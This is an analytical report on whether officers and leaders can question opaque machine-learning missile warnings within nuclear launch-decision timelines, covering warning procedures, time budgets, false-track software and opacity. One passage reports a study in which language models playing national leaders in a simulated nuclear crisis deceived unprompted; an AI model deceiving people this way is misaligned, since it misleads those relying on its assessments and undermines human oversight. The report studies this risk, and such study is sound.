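# Can Officers and Leaders Question a Machine-Learning Missile Warning in the Minutes They Have?

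## How a missile warning is judged, and how many minutes it leaves

Early-warning systems use satellites, radars, computers and crews to detect missile launches and report them to national leaders. Some nuclear-armed states keep the option of firing their own missiles before an attacker's missiles land, which leaves their officers and leaders only minutes to judge whether a warning is real. If the warning came from a program trained on data, and nobody on duty could find out why it had raised the alarm, could officers and leaders question it in those minutes, or would they have to accept it or ignore it?

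Whether officers and leaders can question a machine-learning warning depends largely on who judges warnings now, what words they use, and how long each of them has. The American system is by far the best documented, though much of the detail is old.

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the equipment, procedures and people through which leaders receive warning and give nuclear orders. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that the American version has 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems. One part of American NC3, Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment, collates data from the warning sensors. It produces the attack assessment, which is a judgement for people higher up the chain about whether a detected event is an attack, how large it is and where it is heading.

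Launch on warning means launching nuclear missiles on evidence from sensors, before any enemy warhead has exploded. Sources differ on whether "launch under attack" means the same thing. During the Cold War, the Joint Chiefs of Staff defined both terms as a launch between the detection of an attack and the arrival of the first warhead, according to the National Security Archive (2019), a non-governmental group that publishes declassified records. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, uses "launch under attack" for a launch held until the first detonations.

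The option to launch on warning has been part of American war planning since the late 1970s, and presidents have avoided saying whether they would use it. A Reagan directive among the Archive's documents ruled out relying on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner" but insisted that Soviet planners stay uncertain about it. Hays finds the same deliberate ambiguity today. Nobody outside government can therefore be confident that a president would fire on warning, but the forces and procedures make it possible, so everyone in the chain is under time pressure.

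### From the satellite to the warning crew

An intercontinental missile burns its motors for several minutes after launch. American satellites in geosynchronous and highly elliptical orbits, part of the Space-Based Infrared System, detect the heat. They send their data to a ground station at Buckley, Colorado, where computers and crews turn the data into event reports.

The fullest public account of the crews' procedures comes from Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*. (Peter Hayes, who directs the Nautilus Institute, a think tank, is not the Peter Hays mentioned above.) Hayes works from a 2011 instruction of US Strategic Command, which is in charge of the nuclear forces. The command released the instruction with parts blacked out and may have replaced it since. The instruction divides warning into three jobs. Detection means picking out a launch or a nuclear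 explosion from a background that includes the aurora, solar glare and interference. Discrimination means working out from the event's position and direction whether it threatens the United States or its interests. Notification means sending the result to the command centres by computer link or by voice.

The instruction treats the rate of false reports as something that can be adjusted against the system's ability to do its job, and concedes that the "anomalous report potential can never be eliminated". The same satellites and ground station serve two customers, and the balance differs between them. For short-range missiles in a regional war, commanders want speed and accept more false reports to get it. For an attack on North America, warning must be "unambiguous". Hayes finds the document's frequent use of that word striking, and possibly delusional given how degraded real information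 tends to be.

Warning crews get a lot of practice on real launches, but none on the kind of attack the system exists to detect. Hayes cites six to 20 missiles in an uneventful shift at Buckley, and hundreds in a day during recent wars.

Some of the procedures guard against accidental releases. In peacetime, crews on the regional side must take two separate actions to release a missile message, such as pressing the release button twice. In a crisis, the site commander may drop the second action to save time, even though it takes only a second or two.

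### Questions the command post can ask

The reports go to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command responsible for warning of attack on North America. Two 1985 accounts of what happens there agree on the main points. *Defensive Watch*, by an Air Force officer, appeared in Air & Space Forces Magazine. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a master's thesis by Marsh, a Navy lieutenant, includes a timeline of the whole chain.

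When a launch appears on the screens, the officer in charge of the command post calls the sensor sites to ask whether they see it too. If the sites' own displays are blank, the fault is probably in NORAD's computers or in the lines connecting them to the sites. Meanwhile, as Marsh describes it, a space centre checks whether the object is one of the thousands already in orbit, a solar centre reports any activity on the sun that might have caused a false detection, and an intelligence centre adds what it knows, such as whether the other side had scheduled a test. Each of these questions goes to a source other than the computer, so an officer can ask it without knowing anything about the software.

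Radar comes next. Under a rule called dual phenomenology, two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, usually infrared satellites and radar, must agree before officers treat an attack report as genuine. A natural event that resembles a missile on one kind of sensor is unlikely to resemble one on the other. Sunlight off a cloud might look like a rocket plume in the infrared, but radar won't detect a solid object climbing over the Arctic. Radars in Alaska, Greenland and England cover the polar routes from Russia, and others cover the approaches from the sea.

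Air & Space Forces Magazine describes the rule as "no significant action" until a second source verifies the sighting, with an exception for early and substantial evidence from a single source. Hays thinks a report from the infrared satellites might by itself be enough to wake the president. Officers could therefore be well into the sequence, with leaders on the phone and aircraft moving, while the satellite report is still their only evidence.

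### What "high confidence" means

The NORAD commander assesses all this for the president and, in Marsh's account, reports either "high" or "low" confidence. The commander reports high confidence when the ground stations confirm the launch through more than one type of sensor. Further down the chain, the operator of a coastal radar also reports how confident he or she is that the report is valid, along with the predicted time and place of impact.

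Marsh's description is forty years old, and NORAD may use a finer scale now. The 2011 instruction uses some of the wording from the top of the chain, referring to earlier events that commanders have "assessed as YES". It also has a colour code, but this shows how much of a threat area a type of sensor can cover. Green means 75 per cent or more, yellow means 25 to just under 75, and red means less than 25.

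In this scheme, "high confidence" means that satellite and radar agree; it isn't a probability. A learned model (a program whose behaviour comes from fitting parameters to data) would more naturally produce a number, say 0.93. Somebody would have to decide in advance how that number translates into high, low or YES, and whether a model that had already combined the satellite and radar data could count as confirmation of anything. An officer who sees only the combined number can't tell whether satellite and radar agree, even if the number is very accurate.

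Some events are already hard to label. Marsh notes that when satellite and radar place the same launch in slightly different spots, the display may show two launches. Four or five missiles with debris around them can look like 30. A massive launch is easier to judge than a single missile, because little else resembles it. An apparent single missile could be a test, a stray natural signal or a failed component. Marsh thinks a high-confidence report of one missile would leave the president with an extremely difficult decision.

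### The conferences and the order

During the assessment, officers bring in more senior people through a series of conference calls, of which Marsh describes three. Duty officers at any of four command posts can start a missile display conference, and they hold many of these every year, mostly for routine events. If the NORAD commander judges that the launch may threaten North America, a threat assessment conference brings in senior officers, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. A high-confidence assessment leads to a missile attack conference, which adds the president. When Marsh wrote, nobody had called one. Hays describes much the same series in 2026, with a further conference to oversee the sending of orders.

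A declassified record held by the National Security Archive shows how quickly a missile warning can be judged. On 14 March one year during the Cold War, the Soviet Union launched two missiles from a site near the Kurile Islands. Such launches weren't unusual, but the possible landing points for one of the missiles included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Officers convened a threat assessment conference at 21:32 and ended it five minutes later, once they had established that both missiles were coming down in Kamchatka, on Soviet territory. By then the bomber command had changed its readiness, and the president's airborne command post had begun to roll.

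Five minutes is quick work. It is also about as long as some estimates give a president for the entire decision.

If the assessment holds up, the senior commanders present it to the president along with a set of options. A military aide who stays close to the president carries the briefcase with the war plans, and the president proves his or her identity with codes from a card. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) divides the decision into three phases: assessing the situation, developing and weighing courses of action, and directing the forces. A longer assessment leaves less time for the other two phases.

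An order then goes out as a short encrypted message, over several radio and satellite links at once. The launch crews check that it is authentic and fire. Land-based missiles create most of the time pressure because missiles, unlike bombers, can't turn back, and these sit in silos whose positions the enemy knows. If the president waits, the incoming warheads may destroy them. Submarines at sea don't face this deadline.

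The president, who heads the chain, may also have the least practice of anyone in it. Daniel Karbler, a retired lieutenant general whom New Politics quotes, believes Ronald Reagan was the last president to take part in one of the exercises. Michael Hayden, another retired general, said of the system, "It is not designed to debate the decision" (quoted in NTI's *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, 2016).

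### The minute budget

Marsh's thesis remains unusually useful because it gives a time for each step. The table follows that timeline for a land-based missile with a 30-minute flight and for a submarine missile launched from about 1,000 miles offshore with a 12-minute flight. Times are measured from launch, except in the two rows that give a duration.

| Step | Land-based missile | Submarine missile | Source |
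|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite flags a possible launch | within 30 seconds | within 30 seconds | Marsh |
| Report gives launch point and direction | by minute 2 | by minute 2 | Marsh |
| Warning system and its operators label it threat or no threat | by minute 2.5 | by minute 2.5 | Marsh |
| Radar confirms | between minutes 5.5 and 9.5 | between minutes 5.5 and 9.5 | Marsh; Air & Space Forces Magazine has "minutes" after the satellites |
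| NORAD commander states confidence | between minutes 6 and 10 | between minutes 6 and 10 | Marsh |
| Left for the president (duration) | 14 to 21 minutes | 0 to 3 minutes | Marsh |
| Sending the order and firing (duration) | 3 to 6 minutes | 3 to 6 minutes | Marsh |
| Impact | minute 30 | minute 12 | Marsh |

The warning crew has about two and a half minutes to reach a first verdict, including 30 seconds for the labelling itself. It has another three to seven minutes while everyone waits for radar, and the telephone checks happen during that wait. The senior commander, whose judgment most influences the president, has about 30 seconds to decide between high and low, which is tight even for someone who has followed the event from the start. A commander would have to question a model's output either in those 30 seconds or in the minutes before radar reports.

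In the submarine case, Marsh concludes that the president has three minutes to decide if radar confirmation is as fast as possible and the launch sequence takes three minutes. The president has no time if radar is slow, the launch sequence takes six minutes, or the submarine fires from 500 miles out. By the same arithmetic, a 15-minute flight leaves six minutes at best, and a 10-minute flight leaves one.

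Missing that deadline wouldn't disarm the United States, because its own submarines would survive. But Marsh had in mind an attack meant to paralyse the response by striking Washington, NORAD and the bomber command before land-based missiles arrived. The people who are supposed to weigh the assessment would be among the first targets.

These figures are only one officer's model, and they assume that communications keep working throughout. Computers have become much faster since 1985, so the early steps probably take less time now. Faster computers don't shorten the wait for radar, which depends on when the missile comes into a radar's view. Flight times have hardly changed, at least for ballistic missiles. Hays still gives 15 to 30 minutes of warning for an intercontinental attack, and only minutes for regional, submarine-launched or hypersonic weapons.

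### Where the estimates disagree

Published estimates of the president's share of the warning time range from six to about 20 minutes for a missile with a 30-minute flight. Annie Jacobsen, whose book on nuclear war is discussed in New Politics, puts it at six minutes. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer and leading critic of launch on warning, put it at 10 at most, The Japan Times (2017) reported. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) calculates a maximum of 18 to 28 minutes, but that time must also cover the work of warning crews and commanders.

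Much of the spread comes from what each estimate counts. NTI subtracts only the time needed to launch. Marsh also subtracts detection, radar confirmation and the commander's assessment, then counts all the remaining time as the president's, as if the president were already on the line and briefed. Blair's scenario, as the newspaper describes it, starts with the president asleep at three in the morning and an officer running to the bedroom with the briefcase. Waking, connecting and briefing the president and going through the options could easily account for most of the difference between Marsh's figures and Blair's. Ten minutes or less looks like the safer planning figure for deliberation, and delays could push it below Jacobsen's six.

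Sources disagree less about how long a launch takes after the president decides. Blair, quoted by the Congressional Research Service (2024), said the war room would execute an order in "a minute or so" and land-based missiles would fire two minutes after an order for immediate launch. That fits Marsh's lower figure of three minutes. A 1975 RAND report, among the documents at the National Security Archive, allowed about seven minutes from the president's decision until the missiles reached high altitude. The right figure depends on how far a missile must be from its silo before the warheads arrive. Using the RAND figure reduces Marsh's 14 to 21 minutes for the president to between 13 and 17. Submarine launches take much longer, 12 minutes according to NTI and 15 according to Blair, but they are not as urgent.

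Officials have argued about whether to launch on a warning since before the warning system existed. Around 1960, government analysts expected the first missile-warning radars to give 15 minutes' notice, and they doubted that anyone should fire missiles, which could not be recalled, on a warning system alone. In 1961 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, assured a senator that 15 minutes was enough to assess the warning, convene the president and his advisers, send the order and launch the alert bombers and some of the missiles, though by one account he was furious at the idea of ever launching on a warning.

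### Russia and China

Missiles take about as long to fly in either direction, so Russian leaders have a similar amount of time. In 1983 the president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, whom Marsh cites, said both sides had roughly 30 minutes, and warned that new American missiles in Western Europe would cut that to between five and seven.

Much less is known about how Moscow would use the time. The National Security Archive calls Soviet nuclear strategy largely undocumented. The available evidence suggests that Soviet planners at first thought launch on warning impossible, because their early warning wasn't good enough to act on quickly, but saw a quick launch as more plausible by the early 1980s. Blair argued that launch on warning then became central to the Soviet and later the Russian posture, and Vladimir Putin's public remarks in October 2018 suggest the same. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner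 (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, describe the Russian system as broadly similar to the American one, in that both are vast, decades old, and under a single decision-maker.

The public record on China is even thinner. Saltini and colleagues describe a much simpler system with no Cold War hardware to refit, which lets China adopt current technology faster. If so, learned models could reach Chinese warning centres with fewer old components in the way, but outsiders can mostly only guess how Chinese officers would confirm a warning and how many minutes their leaders would have. Hayes points out that the terms in Strategic Command's instruction are used only by that command and are unknown to its adversaries, so each side has little idea what the other's officers would mean if they reported that they were sure.

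## Where machine learning enters missile warning, and why its outputs are hard to question

Computers already do the first sorting of missile-warning data, and officers have worked with their output for decades. Most of that software follows rules that engineers wrote. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes today's early-warning systems as rule-based programs that identify a launch and its trajectory, then pass the result to human operators to validate.

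A learned model could take over any of three jobs in this chain. It could classify a single sensor track, combine many sensors into one picture, or write an assessment of what the other side is doing and how to respond. How hard its output is to question depends on the job and on the kind of model.

### Thresholds and weights

Saltini and colleagues describe an American system that automatically raises an alert when data, such as a strong heat signature or a ballistic path, exceed a preset threshold. The real thresholds are secret, but a simplified rule might trigger an alert if a hot spot stays above a certain brightness for four scans in a row and moves as a climbing rocket would. An engineer can read that rule, argue that four scans is too few, and change it to five. After a false alarm, the engineer can find the condition that let it through. The operator's screen can also list the conditions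 the hot spot met, in terms the operator already uses.

A neural network, the kind of learned model behind most of the recent progress in AI, has no such conditions. It starts with a list of numbers describing the track. Each unit in the first layer multiplies every number by a weight and adds up the products. If the total is positive, the unit passes it on; otherwise it passes on zero. The next layer does the same with the first layer's results, and a last step converts the final total into a score between 0 and 1. A program, rather than a person, sets the weights during training. It works through thousands of past tracks that people have labelled and nudges each weight in whichever direction reduces the error.

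A network with 40 inputs and two layers of 1,000 units, which is small by current standards, has just over a million of these adjustable numbers. An engineer can print them all, but none represents a brightness limit or a number of scans. If the network gives a sunlit cloud a score of 0.93, the complete explanation is the about one million multiplications that produced it. Explanation methods try to reduce that arithmetic to something a person can read.

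A network like this is hard to read, but once training stops, it gives the same score for the same input every time. Some learned models are easier to read. A decision tree with a dozen branches, trained on the same data, would fit on one page. Mishra and Reiner note that nuclear planners have historically preferred systems whose reasoning is transparent, predictable and verifiable. A large network can be predictable in the narrow sense that its scores are repeatable, and testers can measure how often it is right, but its reasoning isn't transparent.

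### Judging a single track

The simplest use of machine learning in missile warning is classification. The model takes one object's track, a series of measurements from one sensor, and outputs a label (such as missile, aircraft, sunlight or fire) or a score. The officer sees the track and its label on the screen, unless the software scores the track as false and removes it.

The clearest public example of machine learning in missile warning is False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning, which Northrop Grumman developed for the Space-Based Infrared System. The idea won $3 million in an internal Space Force competition. Sodders (2023) reports in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* that Space Force personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with some 1,200 false alarms for every real event. The software analyses dozens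 of features of each track, such as its motion, speed and altitude. In a study of more than 100,000 real and false tracks, the team found it could cut false tracks by 80 per cent without discarding any real event.

Dividing 6,500 by 1,200 gives about five real events a month, which doesn't fit with the six to 20 missiles that Hayes reports for an uneventful shift at Buckley. The two numbers probably count tracks at different stages of processing. If the ratio is right, an 80 per cent cut would still leave 240 false alarms for each real event. The perfect record on real events is hard to interpret without knowing how many the study included. If it had the same mix as daily operations, only about 80 of its 100,000 tracks were real.

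Public accounts differ on whether the software hides doubtful tracks or only labels them. The difference matters a great deal, because officers can question the software's assessment of a track only if they can see the track. Sodders describes a reduction in the false events "presented to operators". Anita McCorvey, whose team proposed the project, told Sodders that she wanted to minimise what operators have to "read, evaluate and understand", which sounds closer to hiding. But John Stengel, a Northrop Grumman director, told the defence news outlet C4ISRNET in January 2024 that the software would mark a track as doubtful and still show it to the operator, who would decide.

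This kind of filter seems unlikely to create a false alarm on its own. If it wrongly keeps a false track, the crew is in the same position as it would be without the filter, except that people may take the track more seriously because it got through. If it wrongly removes a real track, the satellite warning is late or missing, and the first sign of an attack may come from radar several minutes later.

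The software may also be easier to question than the word "learned" suggests. Mishra and Reiner distinguish deep networks from traditional machine learning, which uses features that experts choose beforehand. Neither Sodders nor C4ISRNET specifies the type of model, but a program that uses dozens of named features could be the traditional kind. If it is, an operator could at least find out, for example, that a track scored badly because of its altitude.

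It is unclear whether crews now use the software. The Space Force planned to accept it by early 2025, and Reim's *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* reported that it would go into the satellites' ground stations that year. Agahi's *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, published in November 2026, mentions it only as something the company was developing in 2024.

Even after delivery, the model would need regular retraining. Stengel said that as countries change their weapons, the company has to add the new ones to the training data. The sensors are changing too. *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026) reports that the Space Force has just retired the last two satellites of an older generation and is preparing to field a new set. Officers would therefore be learning to use a model whose behaviour could change with each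 update.

### Combining the sensors

Fusion software takes in readings from many satellites and radars, and perhaps intelligence reports, and identifies which belong to the same object. It produces one picture with one track per object, often with a confidence score. This can help the officer, since good fusion would remove the duplicate launches that Marsh describes.

Fusion can also weaken dual phenomenology, even if the display keeps the satellite and radar readings separate. The software might use the satellite track to decide where to look in the radar data, and then accept a fainter return there than it would elsewhere. This is a sensible way to find weak signals, but it makes the radar's confirmation depend partly on the satellite report that the radar was supposed to check. An officer who saw the two sensors agree would have no sign of this. Rule-based fusion can have the same flaw,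 but an engineer can find the line of code that lowers the radar threshold. In a learned model, the same adjustment could be spread across thousands of weights.

Sensor fusion is already entering American warning centres. Mishra and Reiner cite a NORAD tool called Pathfinder that combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors. The Space Force is also replacing the ground system for its warning satellites with FORGE. In *Sense, Make Sense, Win*, Sodders reports that FORGE should support the round-the-clock warning mission by early 2027 and will later take in data from ground radars, including those used to detect intercontinental missiles. One of FORGE's managers describes matching a satellite detection with radar information inside the system. Sodders mentions no machine learning in FORGE, and its fusion may be entirely rule-based, but FORGE's modular design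 would make it easier to add a machine-learning component later.

In September 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, issued the most detailed public statement of what the Pentagon wants from a learned model of this type. Its call, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, invited companies to propose AI software that would fuse live video, satellite imagery, radar feeds and classified intelligence reports into a continuously updated account of space and missile threats. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, treats it as a missile-defence project. The call doesn't describe a nuclear-warning system or mention nuclear attack.

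Among the call's terms are several that bear directly on whether an operator could question the software:

- Its outputs must come with "transparent reasoning, confidence scoring, and data provenance". Provenance is the record of which sensors, sources and processing steps an output rests on.
- No more than five seconds may pass between the arrival of data and its appearance on the display, and the goal is two.
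- The company must document its algorithms, models and training data so that the government can evaluate them.
- The results must go both to human operators and directly to automated command systems.

DIU sets a measurable limit on delay, five seconds, but doesn't define transparent reasoning, so almost any text that accompanied an alert could pass for it. The volume of data makes the missing definition a bigger problem, because the operator will read only a drastic summary. DIU wants the software to handle bursts of about five gigabytes a minute, or roughly 400 megabytes in the five seconds allowed.

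DIU also hopes for patterns "far beyond the capabilities of human analysis alone". A human could still check some of them, because a pattern can be hard to find but easy to confirm. Once software has pointed to two faint returns that line up, for example, an operator can look at both. Other patterns might consist of slight shifts in hundreds of measurements, which no operator could confirm by looking. Provenance is the most practical of the three demands because it could show an officer whether satellite and radar data both contributed, even if the officer doesn't know how the model weighed them.

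Companies are doing similar work, mostly described as missile defence. Peck reports that Northrop Grumman partnered with the AI firm Camgian in July 2026, and that BAE has partnered with Scale AI. Lockheed Martin's promotional article *From Earth to Orbit* (2026) describes AI that sorts data from missile-warning satellites in seconds and highlights changes that could indicate a threat. The article does not name any nuclear-warning system.

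### Writing the assessment

A model that writes assessments would take in the fused picture, intelligence reports, information about the political situation and perhaps the war plans. It would produce sentences or a ranked list, which might state that a limited attack on the missile fields is probable and that three responses are available. The officer would see a finished paragraph, much like one from a human analyst.

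Intent is much harder to check than a track. A missile eventually lands somewhere, so engineers can find out whether a label was right and use the answer in training. They can rarely find out what a foreign leader meant to do. Agahi argues that AI may be good at detecting launches and still lack the political and military context needed to judge whether a launch is a threat. Some of that context is easy to supply, such as notice of the other side's scheduled tests, but much of it isn't written down anywhere that a model could use.

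An apparent advantage of a language model is that an officer can ask it follow-up questions in plain English. But the replies come from the same model as the assessment. They may sound like reasons without describing what produced the original answer, and unlike a call to a radar site, they add no new evidence about the missiles.

Saltini and colleagues write that command centres already have software that shows leaders options and their consequences, and they expect AI versions to recommend courses of action within moments. They acknowledge that much of their account is inference, because the systems are classified. More than 60 specialists discussed such uses at a meeting in February 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which summarises the discussion, lists advice to the president among the possible uses and reports that participants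 thought decision support could carry extreme risks.

The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* describes AI also entering the systems that predict when an adversary is about to fire. Officers would have less to check in such a prediction than in an ordinary warning, because before a launch there is no rocket plume and nothing for radar to confirm.

The evidence on how language models behave with this kind of material is limited and indirect. The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* describes an early 2026 study in which researchers cast three models as national leaders in a simulated nuclear crisis and gave them intelligence assessments and options for escalation. All three practised deception without being prompted to. The models were playing leaders, and newer ones have since replaced them, so the result doesn't show that a model would mislead its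 own side's officers in a written assessment. It is still a reason to test for such deception before anyone relies on a model's assessments.

### Three sources of opacity

A model is opaque when the person using its output cannot find out why the model produced it. In *How the machine thinks*, a paper about systems such as spam filters and credit scoring, Jenna Burrell traces opacity to secrecy, users' lack of technical knowledge, and the nature and scale of machine-learning algorithms. All three causes apply to missile warning, and each needs a different remedy.

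Secrecy is common in this field, where governments classify their thresholds and companies guard their software. The remedy is to give the right people access, and DIU is attempting this by demanding documentation. Lack of training is another problem, and it depends on who is on duty. A warning officer may know a lot about rocket plumes but very little about statistics, and a president may know little about either. Strategic Command has told Congress that it needs more data scientists. Putting one on every shift would help, as would teaching crews how their software tends to fail.

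Learned models add a new obstacle, which is their complexity. Secrecy and lack of training would stop an officer from questioning a rule-based processor just as easily, but a cleared expert with the full learned model and unlimited time may still be unable to explain a particular score. By contrast, an engineer can trace one alert through rule-based software and understand each step, even if the software is enormous and perhaps nobody on a shift understands all of it.

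The three are hard to tell apart in the time a warning crew has. An officer with 30 seconds can't call the manufacturer, learn statistics or read source code. Replacing a neural network with readable rules would help that officer only if someone had already set up the screen to show the reason for a warning. Readable rules help more when engineers look for mistakes before the system goes into service and when they investigate a false alarm.

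### How far adoption has gone

General Anthony Cotton, then the head of Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". He also promised a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision on nuclear weapons. Because the promise covers "informing" the decision, it appears to include missile warning. But an officer who reads a score and presses a button to release it is in the loop even with no way to question the score.

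Other American statements are mainly about the order to fire. Hays quotes a provision in the defence act for 2025 that says AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. The provision mentions how weapons work, how commands are validated and the need for positive human action in carrying out an order, but not the assessment that leads to the order. Chris McGuire, a former State Department nuclear expert, argues in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that AI has to be "throughout our NC3 complex", including early warning, while the president keeps the decision to use the weapons. On that view, an opaque warning model is acceptable as long as a person gives the order.

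Accounts conflict on whether AI is already part of NC3. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to build AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal decision-making. Five months later, participants at the Federation of American Scientists' meeting took for granted that AI was already in parts of NC3. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as AI. Mishra and Reiner include rule-based programs, and by that definition NC3 has used AI for decades. But the false-track software is machine learning by any definition, and the Space Force intended it for the ground stations of its main warning satellites. Shanahan's judgement therefore seems too broad for missile warning, though it may well hold for decision-making.

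None of this appears to be moving very fast. Scharre and Depp wrote in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (June 2026) that AI in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to uses such as planning, intelligence analysis and office work. Their example of progress in NC3 was cybersecurity.

Shanahan's finding covers Russia and China as well, but outsiders have little information about either country. A speaker on ChinaTalk calls the way each country's military is integrating AI "obviously a well-kept secret". In November 2024 China publicly agreed with the United States that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons, which Scharre and Depp consider a valuable first step. The agreement concerns the use of the weapons, so either country could put a learned model in its warning centres without breaking it.

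Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general, is more worried about AI that reaches nuclear decisions indirectly, through intelligence systems, conventional sensors and office tools that nobody classes as nuclear. He considers this integration "all but certain", and leaders may not know that it has shaped what they are reading. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI, which produces text and images, in assessments that support nuclear options. They would have to do so well before a crisis, because he expects there may be no time to ask during one.

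## The view that an opaque warning can only be ratified or ignored

If officers and leaders have no time to ask how a model arrived at a warning, they may only be able to go along with it or disregard it. Several writers on nuclear risk hold some version of this view. They think a person in the chain does little for safety without grounds for accepting or rejecting the warning.

In *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2015) described following his car's GPS down a forest road that ended in a snow bank. He had trusted the route without knowing how the GPS had picked it. He then imagined an advanced computer warning Russia's leaders, with a high-resolution map, that American missiles were on their way. The leaders "might just trust it without knowing how it came to that conclusion". If a human analyst had made the inference, the leaders could ask how, and challenge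 both the logic and the input data. Tegmark thought a mistake might be harder to clear up in time with a fully computerised system.

An officer who can't follow a model's logic could still check which satellite the data came from, as long as the screen shows it. Tegmark also overrates the analyst a little in his comparison, because a person's account of a snap judgement may be wrong, and a commander with 30 seconds can ask perhaps one question. But an analyst can look again and reconsider, which a trained classifier can't.

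Marion Messmer argues in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Chatham House, 2025) that the danger lies in neural networks. If a network gets something wrong, its operators may lack "sufficient time or information to challenge that decision". Messmer isn't against AI in early warning, and thinks it could reduce the risk of war by giving leaders more time, but worries about a false alarm that nobody can examine. Messmer also cites a conventional precedent from 2003, when American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down several friendly aircraft with human operators in the loop. Human involvement didn't prevent those errors, though the case can't show whether better reasons on the screen would have.

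Alice Saltini's *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2023) reports on a project that brought together experts from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. Saltini argues that if opaque models entered strategic decision-making, their predictions would be "neither accountable nor verifiable". The project also ran two tabletop exercises, in which participants tended to trust the AI's advice when it fitted what they already believed. Those who leaned towards escalation found aggressive advice easier to accept, and those who were reluctant tended to disregard it. This is roughly what the ratify-or-ignore view predicts, although two exercises at one workshop are weak evidence. Many participants also turned to traditional systems instead of the AI, a response the view leaves out.

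Governments usually answer such worries by promising to keep a human in the loop. The Arms Control Association's *Mitigating the Risks of AI in Nuclear Operations* notes that the major nuclear powers support the principle but haven't agreed how to put it into practice. Saltini and Pan (2024) argue in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* that operators may trust an AI system too much, or distrust it completely and hesitate when speed matters, and that either can distort decisions even when the system is working properly. They consider the promise "little more than an illusion of safety" unless states can also show that the chance of an accidental launch stays below a set number.

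They propose estimating that chance with an event tree, a method from the nuclear power industry. The tree might start with a model producing false threat data. One branch gives the probability that backup systems correct the data, and another gives the probability that operators check the source data and catch the error. The chance of an accident is the chance that every safeguard fails. If operators accept whatever the screen shows them, their check always fails and does nothing to reduce the chance of an accident.

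### The argument in four steps

None of these writers sets the argument out formally. In its strongest form, it would go something like this:

1. An officer or leader controls the response to a warning only if he or she can contest the reasons for it.
2. An opaque model gives no reasons that anyone on duty can contest.
3. The deadline leaves no time to investigate the event by other means.
4. The officer or leader can therefore only accept the warning or reject it.

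This view depends mostly on the claim that control requires reasons that can be contested, and there is a good case for that claim. An officer may have the authority to refuse a warning but nothing to base a refusal on. If the officer accepts every alarm, removing the officer would change nothing. If the officer refuses some at random, those refusals will discard warnings of real attacks as readily as false alarms.

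Experiments on explanations could still undermine step 1. If people who see a model's reasons catch no more of its mistakes than people who see only its answer, reasons matter less for control than the argument assumes.

Step 2 depends partly on whether a model can indicate when there is good reason to doubt its score. A reliable signal that an event looks unlike anything in the training data would give an officer a reason to hold back, even without an explanation of the score.

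Step 3 fails if officers can check a warning from outside the model in the time they have. The step looks weakest for a land-based missile, because the crew has several minutes before radar data arrives and can make phone calls in that time. It looks much stronger for a missile from a nearby submarine, when the president may have no time at all. Slovic and Lin (2026) add in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current AI can overwhelm decision-makers with information in a crisis, so evidence could arrive in time and still go unread.

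The conclusion also does not follow from the premises. Officers who do not understand the model can still convene a conference, move aircraft or report low confidence, all of which fall between accepting the warning and rejecting it. The president's decision about land-based missiles is much closer to a choice between those two, because waiting until the warheads arrive has the same effect on those missiles as rejecting the warning.

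### What an unexplained alarm tells an officer

An example with invented numbers shows what an officer would rely on in accepting or rejecting a warning. Suppose that in ordinary times the chance of a nuclear attack in any hour is 1 in 10 million, and that the model detects 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm once in 100,000 hours, or about once in 11 years.

A billion such hours would include 100 attacks, and the model would detect 99 of them. It would also raise about 10,000 false alarms, so an alarm that an officer hears has about a 1 per cent chance of being real.

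Now suppose a crisis raises the chance of attack to 1 in 10,000 per hour, which adds up to a little under 2 per cent over a week. A billion such hours would contain 100,000 attacks. The model would detect 99,000 of them and still raise about 10,000 false alarms, so the same alarm would now mean about a 91 per cent chance of attack.

An alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate, which here is 0.99 / 0.00001, or 99,000.

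| Chance of attack in that hour, before the alarm | Chance of attack after the alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 1% |
| 1 in 1 million | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% |

The alarm looks the same in every row. It is strong evidence, but its strength was fixed when engineers built and tested the model, and the officer can't change it by looking harder. The officer can only judge which row applies, which is a political question. Nobody can estimate the hourly chance of a nuclear attack to within a factor of ten, and an error that large in either direction from the crisis figure could put the probability that an attack is under way anywhere from about even to nearly certain.

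Reasons would give the officer information that political knowledge could not. Suppose the screen showed that the score depended mainly on a bright patch at the edge of a sunlit cloud, and that such patches are ten times as common in false alarms as in real ones. The odds that the warning was real would fall by a factor of ten, and the probability would drop from 91 per cent to about 50.

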